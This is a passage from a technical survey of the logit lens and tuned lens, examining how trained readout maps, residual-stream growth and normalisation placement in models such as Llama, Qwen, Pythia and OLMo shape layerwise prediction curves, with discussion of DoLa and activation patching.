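Each map starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with momentum, using 262,144 tokens per step, or about 66 million in all. A small weight decay limits the size of the parameters. Training all the maps for one model takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. For Pythia 12B, each layer's map has about 26 million parameters, a tenth as many as a separate unembedding matrix would need. Belrose and colleagues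 found that training new unembedding matrices took longer and often gave worse results.

Where possible, "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" trained each map on held-out text from the model's own training collection. No such set was public for GPT-2 or BLOOM, so it used the Pile, the collection used to train GPT-Neo and Pythia. The text used to train the maps therefore matched some models' training data more closely than others'.

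### How much the correction helps

Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on the true next token, is lower when predictions are better. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families, and its curves for Pythia models of different sizes lay closer together. On BLOOM 560M, it was better both with and without the last layer, so the trained map does more than replace that layer. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens greatly reduced the average error of 4 to 5 bits.

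The maps also provide a test of representational drift. Belrose and colleagues applied the map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to another layer and measured how much the loss rose, which they call the transfer penalty. Penalties were small between neighbouring layers. They had a Spearman correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the layers' covariances, so a map tended to work better on layers whose states varied in similar ways. These results fit the account of drift, but they are weak evidence that covariance itself matters, because distance between layers alone could raise the penalty and lower the similarity.

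The penalty was also larger when a map trained on a layer with the two outliers was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case. The distance between the layers is the same in both directions and cannot explain this difference, so the difference is better evidence that the outliers affect the readings.

The tuned lens could achieve low perplexity by using features that the model does not use. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that most influence the lens's output. They replaced the hidden state's component along each direction with its average value, then ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model's output. The lens thus relies largely on features that the later layers also use.

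The choice of lens can reverse a result about depth. For 11 sets of multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the layer at which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing and the training step at which the model settled on that answer. With the tuned lens, answers that took longer to learn tended to stop changing at later layers in every set. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation between layer and training step was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The logit lens gave the higher correlation in three of the other sets.

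### What each map learns from its own model

A tuned lens makes the intermediate layers of GPT-Neo and BLOOM readable, but it uses a separately trained map for every layer of every model instead of one shared procedure. Differences between two models' tuned-lens curves can therefore come from the trained maps as well as from the models themselves.

The loss determines what happens when a hidden state contains no useful information. The best the lens can do then is to return the same distribution q for every text. Its average loss splits into two parts:

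average of KL(p ‖ q) = average of KL(p ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

The lens cannot change the first part. The second is zero when q equals p̄, the model's average output, in which common tokens such as "the" and the comma rank highest. A well-trained lens will therefore show common tokens wherever a state is uninformative, even if the model has done nothing to promote them.

The first part also differs between models. Suppose two kinds of text are equally frequent. Model T predicts token A with probability 0.9 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, while model U predicts it with 0.7 and 0.3. Both average 0.5. A layer whose state carries no information about the kind of text would predict this average, which diverges from the final prediction by 0.53 bits in T and 0.12 bits in U. T's layer looks further from the final prediction only because T's final predictions are more confident.

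The same caution applies to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026), which uses the divergence that remains after applying tuned lenses to compare GPT-Neo-2.7B with Pythia-2.8B, among other pairs. Those two models are similar in size and were trained on the same data collection, so the difference in their confidence should be small.

### Do early layers really guess common words?

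*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* is the main study of common words in tuned-lens readings. It covers GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using maps published by the lens's developers. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first for more than 75 per cent of the texts, compared with about 33 per cent at the output. The model had replaced almost 80 per cent of those early guesses by the last layer. The other three models showed a similar pattern, and the paper concludes that language models begin with statistical guesses and refine them.

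The logit lens showed the opposite pattern. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the early layers, which the paper attributes to a failure to decode those layers. Missing outlier dimensions may partly explain this failure.

The paper tests whether the tuned lens creates the preference for common words. In early layers, the lens's average probabilities for frequent tokens match those of the final output, so the lens does not overestimate their probability on average. But the training loss favors this match, so the result does not show whether the preference comes from the hidden state or from the lens's learned bias b_ℓ.

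In a second test, the lens for Pythia-6.9B was retrained with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers, which is harder to explain as a direct effect of training on "the". But the other common tokens kept their full weight, and Macocco and colleagues found that frequent tokens tend to share large entries in the same dimensions of W_U. A map that learned to raise "of" and "a" may therefore have raised "the" too.

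The paper also argues that the same loss applies at every layer, yet common words dominate only the early ones. This fits the paper's account, but it fits equally well if early states carry less information than later ones. In both cases, a linear map can recover less of the final prediction from early layers. Whether the model actively proposes "the" at layer 1 remains open. The finding also covers only four pre-norm models, which do not include GPT-Neo, BLOOM or OPT.

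Another experiment checked the tuned lens against the models' behaviour. The researchers took a hidden state from a sentiment question, answered "positive" or "negative", and inserted it while the model was processing a multiple-choice question, answered A to D. When they inserted it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Beyond a certain layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The tuned lens estimate of where this switch happens was close to that layer in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B, where words such as "neutral" and lower-case letters ranked among the valid answers and pushed the estimate to a later layer.

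### Two lenses on one model

When trained lenses give different top tokens for two models, the difference could come partly from the lenses. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, fitted several kinds of trained lens to GPT-2 small, including one with a full matrix at each layer and one whose matrix was the identity plus a product of two smaller matrices. These two lenses had the same total number of parameters. Averaged over the 12 layers, their divergences from the model's output were nearly equal, at 0.543 and 0.539, but their top tokens matched only 79 per cent of the time.

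Initializing the tuned lens at the identity can also affect its output. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied the same recipe to the recurrent networks Mamba and RWKV and compared them by relative depth with a transformer, all trained on the Pile. The tuned lens beat the logit lens at every layer, but in Mamba, the only model with tied embeddings, it still returned the input token at the earliest layers. A trained lens should return common words when the state is uninformative and likely continuations when it is informative. The input token is usually neither, so 250 training steps may have been too few to move the map away from the identity.

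More training would not remove every difference. Pettyjohn and colleagues report that the developers of the Jacobian lens, a readout that needs no such training, observed that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate steps. If a hidden state contains "France" and a request for its capital, the trained matrix may combine them into "Paris" before the model's own layers do. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which trains separate lenses for each of its models, accordingly treats the readings as a measure of how accessible a prediction is and says they do not identify the layers that compute it.

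The correction does not always help. *LatentLens* (2026) trains tuned lenses on pieces of images that a separate network has converted into vectors for a language model, then counts how many readings are interpretable. For OLMo-7B, the share fell from 34.3 per cent with the logit lens to 25.2 per cent with the tuned lens. Two of the other three combinations also got worse, and the last improved by only 1.8 points.

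### Comparisons with a shared reference

Some comparisons avoid part of the problem by using the same map for both models. Belrose and colleagues applied the maps trained for LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by further training LLaMA, while using Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. The divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with maps trained for Vicuna, and on a set of conversations there was no significant difference. When the two models share a map, differences between their readings are not due to A_ℓ or b_ℓ. GPT-Neo and BLOOM cannot share a map because their coordinates developed independently.

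Scoring the readings against something other than each model's own output also helps. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing wrongly answered examples, followed by new questions. In all three models, accuracy on the new questions peaked about 40 to 45% of the way through the layers and fell to chance by the last layer. The lens had learned to imitate the final output, but that output was no better than guessing here, so imitation alone does not explain the correct answers. Because the result concerns accuracy on a task, it would not show which model forms an ordinary next-word prediction first.

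*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses text generated by hidden Markov models, simple random processes whose true next-token probabilities are known. It fits tuned lenses to Qwen 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 models and measures how far each layer's predictions are from the true probabilities. The models therefore share a reference, but each still has its own trained lenses, and the method works only for artificial text.

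## Llama beside Pythia, Qwen and other pre-norm models

Most studies that compare model families use the plain logit lens instead of training a lens for each model. They apply it to pre-norm models such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and EleutherAI's Pythia. The residual stream is a plain sum in all three, so the lens has the same definition in each, but several design differences still affect the resulting curves.

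| Family | Normalisation | Bias in the final normalisation | Blocks within a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | Yes | Attention, then MLP |
| Pythia | LayerNorm | Yes | Attention and MLP in parallel |
| Llama | RMSNorm | No | Attention, then MLP |
| Qwen 2.5 | RMSNorm | No | Attention, then MLP |

A Llama layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(RMSNorm₁(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(RMSNorm₂(h′))

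Every RMSNorm in Llama, including the final one, has its own gain but no bias, so Llama's vocabulary projections lack the fixed offset that favors common words in GPT-2 small.

Tools written for GPT-2 did not work on these models without changes. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) describes a toolkit for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that uses hooks, small functions that copy a vector while the model runs, to record the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after each of them. The toolkit's lens formula includes the final normalisation. The paper's equation for a layer omits the old hidden state, so a layer rebuilt from it would replace the residual stream instead of adding to it. The toolkit's readings probably don't share this mistake, because the hooks run on the original models.

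### Why the residual stream grows

Each block in a pre-norm model adds a vector u to the stream h, and nothing rescales the sum. The new length follows from

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

If u is orthogonal to h, the middle term is zero and the stream gets longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this to estimate that L independent writes of length 1 produce a stream of length about √L, so 100 writes give a length of about 10. The stream grows faster if the writes point partly along it. Early in training, when the layers' outputs point in roughly the same direction as the embedding, the length can grow almost in proportion to the number of layers, according to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026).

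A layer can lengthen the residual stream even when the vector it adds points slightly against the stream. Suppose the stream has length 1, the added vector has length 0.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.1. The squared length of their sum is 1 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.15, so the stream becomes about 7 per cent longer.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, explain why later layers tend to lose influence. At the start of training, every block adds a vector of the same expected length to the residual stream, because every block receives normalised inputs. The residual vector is longer in later layers, so adding a vector of the same length changes its direction less. Training can make later blocks add longer vectors, but weight decay discourages the larger weights this requires.

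The normalisation gains can also enlarge the outputs of later blocks. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that these gains are the likely source of large block outputs, since regularisation limits the other weights. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found in *LayerRoPE* that the gains before the MLP blocks in Llama-2 7B rise almost steadily with depth.

The amount of growth differs between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the stream became 4.3 times longer over the layers it analysed in GPT-2 small, and 4.4 times longer in Qwen3-8B-Base. In Gemma-2-2B, which also normalises what each block writes, the factor was 1.5. Despite the similar totals for GPT-2 small and Qwen3-8B-Base, the length grew by about 11 per cent per layer in GPT-2 small and 33 per cent in Qwen3-8B-Base.

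*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that this growth has little direct effect on the next block, which depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length. A logit lens that includes the final normalisation also discards length. Growth still affects such a lens indirectly, by limiting how far each write can change the stream's direction.

### The same write in a short and a long stream

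Suppose a block adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 10, it turns by arctan(5/10), or about 27 degrees. If it has length 100, it turns by arctan(5/100), or about 3 degrees.

The effect on a reading is just as uneven. One example has two tokens, A and B, an RMSNorm without a gain, and the identity matrix as W_U.

| State before the write | Probability of A | State after adding (0, 5) | Probability of A |
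|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.80 | (10, 5) | 0.65 |
| (100, 0) | 0.80 | (100, 5) | 0.79 |

The block adds the same evidence for B in both rows, but the curve drops by 15 points in the first row and by one point in the second. A flat stretch late in the curve can therefore mean either that the blocks add little to the residual stream, or that they add as much as before to a stream with a much larger norm.

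Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer of the 24-layer Pythia-410M turns the hidden state. Most middle layers turned it by about 26 degrees, close to the first row of the example, while the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. The reading just before the last layer therefore comes from a state that points in a very different direction from the final states W_U was trained on.

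Csordás and colleagues found that neighbouring hidden states in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B often have a cosine similarity close to 1, so the turns are much smaller. The number of layers may explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues found that the average turn in the middle layers of Pythia models is roughly inversely proportional to depth. If this held for Llama, 80 layers would give turns of about 8 degrees, or a cosine similarity of 0.99.

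This rule gives some support to matching models by relative depth, since each layer in a model with twice as many layers turns the stream about half as far. But Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated. Small turns in unrelated directions partly cancel, so four turns of 10 degrees produce a net turn of about 20 degrees, not 40. The streams of two models at the same relative depth may therefore have moved different distances from their starting points.

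### How much the lens leaves out

The growth of the residual stream also sets a lower limit on the size of the later updates, which the logit lens treats as zero. If the stream has length 10 at some layer and length 100 at the end, the later layers' updates must sum to a vector of length at least 90, which is at least nine times as long as the vector the lens uses at that layer.

If the norm of the residual stream grows by a factor g, the norm of the discarded part is at least 1 − 1/g times that of the final state. This minimum, calculated from the reported growth factors, is about 77 per cent for the first analysed layer of GPT-2 small and Qwen3-8B-Base, and 33 per cent for Gemma-2-2B. The true share can be much larger, because later writes may cancel much of the early state. "The prediction if the later layers added nothing" has the same formula in every model, but it is a more drastic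 hypothetical when the stream grows quickly.

The growing gains in Llama-2 7B cause another problem when each hidden state is projected through the next block's normalisation instead of the final one. If every component of the gain doubled between layers 5 and 25, the same hidden state would produce logit gaps twice as large at layer 25, making the later prediction look more confident. Srivastava and Kanan found that about 99 per cent of the gain's dimensions follow nearly the same upward path. The remaining 1 per cent change the gain's direction, which can also change the order of the tokens. Using the final normalisation at every layer avoids both effects.

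### The change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. They compared each reading with the model's output by measuring the KL divergence and counting how many of the five most likely tokens the two distributions share. Around the middle of the network, the KL divergence begins to fall and the token overlap rises sharply.

The vector each layer adds to the residual stream gets shorter relative to the stream at about the same depth where the cosine between the two changes sign. The relative length rises again in the last few layers. The cosine is negative in much of the first half, meaning that those layers partly erase what the stream contains, and positive in the second half. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token distribution.

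The lens curves are weaker support for this conclusion than they may seem, because the falling KL divergence and the smaller writes to the residual stream are partly the same finding. If the later layers barely change the stream's direction, it is already close to its final direction, so the lens must give nearly the final prediction.

Skipping layers gives better evidence because it uses only the model's own computation. The researchers removed one layer's contribution at earlier positions in a text and measured the change at later positions. The change was small for layers in the second half of the model, apart from a few near the top. When they skipped a layer at every position, however, skipping one in the second half affected the output about as much as skipping an earlier one. The second half thus contributes to the current prediction but computes little that is used at later positions.

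Unless otherwise noted, the results come from only ten random problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. Csordás and colleagues chose maths because earlier studies had found it especially sensitive to missing layers. For the skipping tests, they reported the largest effect over all prompts and positions, so a low value means none of the ten problems showed a large effect. A computation that the model rarely needs could still be absent from ten problems, and results from maths questions reveal little about ordinary prose.

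### Qwen 3 32B and the limits of relative depth

Llama 3.1 8B and 405B behaved much like the 70B model. Qwen 3 8B and 14B showed a similar but weaker pattern. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the later layers contributed more than the early ones. Its early layers didn't seem to build on what other early layers had computed at previous positions, and the model began to combine this information at around layer 40 of 64.

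At a relative depth of about 0.63 (layer 40 in Qwen 3 32B), Llama 3.1 70B is already refining its next-token distribution, whereas Qwen is only starting to combine information from earlier in the text. Matching their layers by relative depth would therefore pair layers that do different things. Both models are pre-norm and use RMSNorm, so this design does not determine where a model shifts from combining context to refining its prediction.

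Relative depth worked better for matching layers in a test within one model family. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth generally gave the best predictions. The test covered only one pair of models, which share a tokenizer, so it doesn't show that Llama and Qwen layers would also match by relative depth.

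Even in one family, the measured depth of the transition depends on the definition. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, studied Qwen 2.5 models and gave the transition three definitions: the layer where the cosine between writes and stream turns positive, the layer where the lens's KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and the layer where its top-five overlap first exceeds 0.3. The instruction-tuned models gave these relative depths on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding:

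| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL below half its maximum | Top-five overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, and the cosine places their change at nearly the same depth. The KL divergence places it four layers later in the 7B model, so a study that used only the lens could report that the larger model reaches its final prediction later.

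The half-maximum rule can also fail badly. For a 1.5B reasoning model based on Qwen, it placed the transition at layer 1 on GSM8K, but at layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on a set of contest problems. An unusually high first reading could produce the layer 1 result. If the KL divergence started at 20 and dropped to 9 at the next layer, it would already be below half its maximum, even if it stayed at 9 for most of the network. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens measures are somewhat unstable.

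### A correct answer that later layers override

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) compared Llama-3.2-1B with Pythia-1B on a labelling task. Each prompt contained eight labelled examples, such as "barks, fetches sticks" with the label "dog", followed by a new description to label. In the misleading condition, all eight examples had the label "cat" and the new description was of a dog. The control condition used balanced labels. An answer counted as correct if the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

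The misleading labels reduced the final accuracy of both models to zero. In Llama, however, the logit lens was close to 100 per cent accurate at layers 9 to 11 of 16, both with the misleading labels and in the control. By layer 14, its accuracy had fallen to zero with the misleading labels and 49 per cent in the control. Pythia also appeared to encode the correct answer and then override it, but more gradually, across layers 7 to 11. Comparing only the final outputs would miss these correct intermediate readings.

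The sharper drop in Llama is hard to attribute to a difference between the two models. Both have 16 layers, but Pythia's lens includes a final bias and Llama's does not. Accuracy depends only on whether "dog" or "cat" has the larger logit, so a small offset from this bias can shift the layer at which a gradual change becomes visible or make the change look more sudden. The software also added a beginning-of-text token to Llama's prompts but not to Pythia's.

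Comparing conditions within each model avoids these problems because both conditions use the same weights, lens, answer tokens and test items. A fixed preference for one answer would affect both conditions equally, so it can't explain why the curves separate in the upper layers.

The control does less to support the claim that the middle layers encode the correct answer, because the accuracy scores cover only descriptions of dogs. A lens that favoured "dog" at layer 10 whatever the text would score 100 per cent in both conditions. Liu repeated the final-output test with the labels reversed and found the same collapse in several Pythia models, but that does not test the lens's readings at the middle layers. Running the lens on descriptions of cats would show whether its preferred answer changes with the text.

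### What activation patching adds

Liu also used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. For each test item, the experiment took attention outputs from the control run and inserted them into the misleading run at the last token. It then measured how much of the lost probability of "dog" returned:

recovery = (P_patched − P_misleading) / (P_control − P_misleading)

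This result does not depend on reading intermediate states through W_U, because the model itself processes the inserted vectors and produces the final probability.

In Pythia, patching layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the control value of 0.443. Liu reports an average recovery of 98.4 per cent. This set of layers ranked second among the 560 possible sets of three, which recovered 18 per cent on average. In Llama, the best three layers recovered 41.9 per cent, and it took five layers to reach 89.2 per cent.

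The lens shows a sharper override in Llama, but patching shows that the attention outputs responsible for it are spread over more layers. Llama's five layers were 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15. Three of these come before the fall in lens accuracy, when the lens reading still favoured "dog" almost every time. The lens may show when accumulated evidence for "cat" outweighs the evidence for "dog", while patching also finds layers that supplied the evidence earlier.

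Patching can show that certain attention outputs are sufficient to restore the answer, but not that they are necessary. In Pythia, patching four attention heads together closed 87.6 per cent of the gap. But disabling the heads that a separate analysis had linked most strongly to the error did not remove it, apparently because other heads could produce the same error.

### Common stages in models with different layers

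A Pythia layer gives both its blocks the same hidden state:

h_next = h + Attention(Norm₁(h)) + MLP(Norm₂(h))

In Llama, the MLP can use the attention output from the same layer, whereas in Pythia that output doesn't reach an MLP until the next layer. A 16-layer Llama can therefore run up to 32 sequential steps, compared with 16 in a 16-layer Pythia. Llama also has a hidden state between attention and the MLP that researchers can project onto the vocabulary, which Pythia lacks.

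Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, nevertheless found similar stages in 16 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Microsoft Phi families. They ran the models on a million tokens of text from the Pile, removed or swapped layers, and measured how the output changed. Together with other tests, this led them to propose four overlapping stages:

1. The first layers combine pieces of words and nearby context.
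2. The next layers build features, such as which meaning of "bank" applies.
3. From about the middle of the network, the layers turn these features into predictions.
4. The last layers remove unlikely candidates and sharpen the distribution.

The logit lens mainly provides evidence for the later stages. The KL divergence between its predictions and the final output falls steadily from around the middle layers, and the decline was steeper and smoother in GPT-2 and the newer Phi models than in Pythia. Over the same layers, Lad and colleagues found more neurons whose output weights raise the scores of particular tokens. They identified these neurons by multiplying the weights by W_U, so this evidence misses the same kind of information as the lens.

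Removing layers does not have this weakness. In every model tested this way, removing the first layer severely damaged the output, while removing a middle layer did far less harm. Swapping the last two layers was very damaging in some models, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. GPT-2's last layer therefore seems to do less conversion that other layers can't do, which is consistent with its middle layers being readable.

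Lad and colleagues gave all the models the same weight preprocessing, which should make the readings easier to compare. One step merges each normalisation's gain and bias into the matrix that follows. Another subtracts the average over the vocabulary from each row of W_U, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A third centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the components of each vector they add average to zero.

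Centring the writes does not change the output of a LayerNorm model, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. The paper gives this as its reason for centring, but Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. In the toy models P and Q, centring changes the final state from (3, 1) to (1, −1) and raises token A's probability from 0.71 to 0.88. Applied literally, centring would alter the outputs of Llama and Qwen but not those of GPT-2 and Pythia. If the software skipped centring for RMSNorm models, the readings would be sound, though the preprocessing was not quite identical across models.

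The common stages suggest that broad features of the curves can persist when blocks change from sequential to parallel, but they don't make the exact layers comparable. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate and say they did not isolate the causes of the differences between models.

### DoLa: a practical test of early readings

DoLa uses the logit lens to improve the factual accuracy of a model's answers. It assumes that later layers add factual knowledge, so it gives extra weight to tokens that gain probability between an early layer and the last one. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families.

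At each step, DoLa takes a set of candidate layers and finds the one whose reading q_P differs most from the final distribution q_L. It then calculates

new probability of x ∝ q_L(x) / q_P(x)

for tokens that are sufficiently likely at the last layer, and gives all other tokens a probability of zero. A setting called α controls this cutoff.

The formula shows why DoLa can fail on a model with uninformative early readings. Suppose three tokens have final probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the early reading gives each token 0.001, dividing by these values leaves their proportions unchanged. If it instead gives the first token 0.004 and the others 0.001, the new probabilities are 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32, and the second token becomes the most likely. This helps only if the early layer favoured a poor answer.

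TruthfulQA is a set of questions that often attract popular but false answers. Its MC2 score is the share of probability that a model gives to the correct answers among the choices. With the best settings for each model, Da Silva and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | MC2 without DoLa | MC2 with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
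| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The OLMo model here is from the first generation, which does not have OLMo 2's reordered norm. The DoLa paper reported a score of 0.64 for Llama 1 7B. According to Da Silva and colleagues, the paper's calculation omitted the final softmax and so favoured longer answers. Making all of the ordinary model's logits positive and then adding 20 to each produced a similar score of 0.62 without using an early layer.

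One possible reason for the mixed results is that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through most layers and then rose at the same layer, so earlier readings did little to tell them apart. The paper's formula for the lens also leaves out the final normalisation. If the code does the same, the hidden states in early layers, which have small norms, would give small logits and nearly equal probabilities. Dividing by those probabilities would then change little, whatever information the hidden states contain.

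The scores also depend heavily on α. Da Silva and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best MC1, a separate score for picking the single correct answer, and reported MC2 with those settings. For Qwen 2 72B, the chosen α of 0.5 gave an MC2 of 0.46, but an α of 0.1 with the same candidate layers would have given 0.60, a much smaller loss. OLMo's score ranged from 0.40 to 0.51 across the values of α. The table therefore shows that DoLa does not transfer reliably, but the size of each model's gain or loss would change with different settings.

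Pythia gained the most from DoLa on TruthfulQA but lost accuracy on FACTOR, where a model must choose the factual continuation of a news text. Its FACTOR accuracy fell from 51 to 48 per cent, while Llama 1 7B's rose from 58 to 63.

### Why these tests don't isolate architecture

Lad and colleagues found similar stages across model families, while Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa, a method based on layerwise readings, works on some families and not on others. These results are compatible because two models can both start forming predictions near their middle layers but favour different tokens in earlier layers, and DoLa depends on those earlier tokens.

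Neither study shows how much of the similarity or difference comes from architecture. OLMo 7B, Llama 1 7B and Qwen 2 7B differ in normalisation, but also in training text and tokenizers. Da Silva and colleagues list their vocabularies as about 50,000, 32,000 and 152,000 tokens respectively. Llama 1 7B was trained on about 1 trillion tokens and Qwen 2 on more than 7 trillion. The vocabulary determines which pieces of words the model must predict, so it affects what W_U learns and what each reading contains. Similarities are just as hard to attribute, because models trained on similar web text may develop similar stages whatever their design.

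Da Silva and colleagues looked for a link between DoLa's failures and features such as the number of layers, the type of attention and the vocabulary size, and found no clear pattern. Their table of architectures wrongly lists LayerNorm for Llama, Mistral and Qwen, which all use RMSNorm, so it could not have revealed an effect of using RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm.

Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B come closer to a controlled comparison because they have the same number of layers, hidden size, attention type and vocabulary size, although Llama 2 was trained on twice as much text and accepts longer inputs. DoLa raised the MC2 score by 0.11 in Llama 1 and by only 0.01 in Llama 2, which suggests that training can matter even when the architecture barely changes. However, the best settings used only the upper half of the layers as candidates for Llama 1 and all of them for Llama 2. When both models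 used the upper half and an α of 0.1, each scored 0.44, and much of the apparent difference disappeared.

A firmer test would train several models on the same text with the same tokenizer and change only one part of the design. Srivastava and Kanan did this with Llama-style models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, varying the normalisation but keeping the data and its order the same. They tuned the learning rate separately for each version, so that no design suffered from a setting chosen for another, and compared the models by loss and benchmark scores. Applying the logit lens to such models would show how much the normalisation alone changes the curves.

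## OLMo and Gemma: normalising what each block writes

The OLMo models allow a comparison within one family, because the Allen Institute for AI changed where it applies normalisation between versions and published its reasons. The first versions are pre-norm, while OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 use reordered norm, which normalises each block's output instead of its input. Gemma 2 normalises both. The residual stream is still a plain sum in all of these models, so the definition of the logit lens still applies. However, the placement of normalisation changes the size of the vectors in the sum, which can shift the logit-lens curves.

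### From OLMo 1 to OLMo 3

Walsh and colleagues list these changes, among others:

| | OLMo 1 | OLMo-0424 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | LayerNorm without gain or bias | LayerNorm without gain or bias | RMSNorm |
| Applied to | Block inputs | Block inputs | Block outputs |
| Queries and keys | No limit | Clipped at 8 | RMSNorm |
| Weight decay on embeddings | Yes | Yes | No |

A layer in the early models follows the same two equations as a Llama layer, with LN(x) = (x − μ)/σ in place of RMSNorm. A layer in OLMo 2 computes

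h′ = h + RMSNorm₁(Attention(h))

h_next = h′ + RMSNorm₂(MLP(h′))

In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues describe the same arrangement in OLMo 3. Their tables label it "post", for post-sublayer norm, which is easy to confuse with the post-norm of the 2017 transformer.

LN has no learned parameters in early OLMo models, so two common mistakes with the lens are harmless there: using the next block's normalisation instead of the final one, and normalising twice. Both mistakes matter in OLMo 2, where each RMSNorm has its own gain. Using a normalisation from inside the layer makes even less sense in OLMo 2 than in Llama, because training fits its gain to a block's output rather than to the residual stream.

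Walsh and colleagues found no difference between parameter-free LayerNorm and RMSNorm in their tests, and chose RMSNorm as the safe standard option. They moved the normalisation to make training more stable.

### Why the normalisation moved

During the training of OLMo-0424, the loss sometimes jumped, often after a jump in the size of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights. Larger models had more of these jumps. Walsh and colleagues defined a spike score to measure them, the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000. Normalising both the block outputs and the queries and keys lowered the gradient's spike score from 0.108 to 0.069, but neither change gave good results alone.

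The equations suggest why the two changes belong together. An attention block compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and their dot product determines how much information it takes from there. In OLMo 2 the block reads the residual stream without normalising it. Doubling the length of the hidden states would double the queries and keys and so quadruple the dot products. OLMo 2 prevents this by normalising both vectors:

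q̂ = γ_q ⊙ q/RMS(q)

k̂ = γ_k ⊙ k/RMS(k)

where γ_q and γ_k are learned gains. When Bertsch and colleagues normalised block outputs without this step, training consistently diverged before 140 billion tokens.

The MLP has no such protection. In both Llama and OLMo 2, the lens gives the same reading for two hidden states that differ only in length. In Llama, the next MLP also writes the same vector for both. In OLMo 2, it may write different vectors, because the output of its activation function, SwiGLU, is not proportional to its input. The length of the stream can therefore carry information that later blocks use but the lens discards.

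Walsh and colleagues also stopped applying weight decay to the embeddings, which had made them very small. The derivative of a normalisation grows as its input shrinks, so small embeddings produced large gradients in the early layers, where the stream is mostly embedding. The spike score was 0.16 in a run with this weight decay and 0.092 in a run without it.

The length of the embedding also affects how long the input token stays visible in the readings. OLMo 2 7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and its embedding values start training with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives an embedding a length of about 1.3. A normalised write with a gain of 1 has a length of √4096, or 64, which is about 50 times as long. At the start of training, the embedding is therefore only a very small part of the hidden state after the first block. Training changes both lengths, so this calculation does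 not show how quickly the input token disappears from the readings in the finished model.

### Gemma's two normalisations

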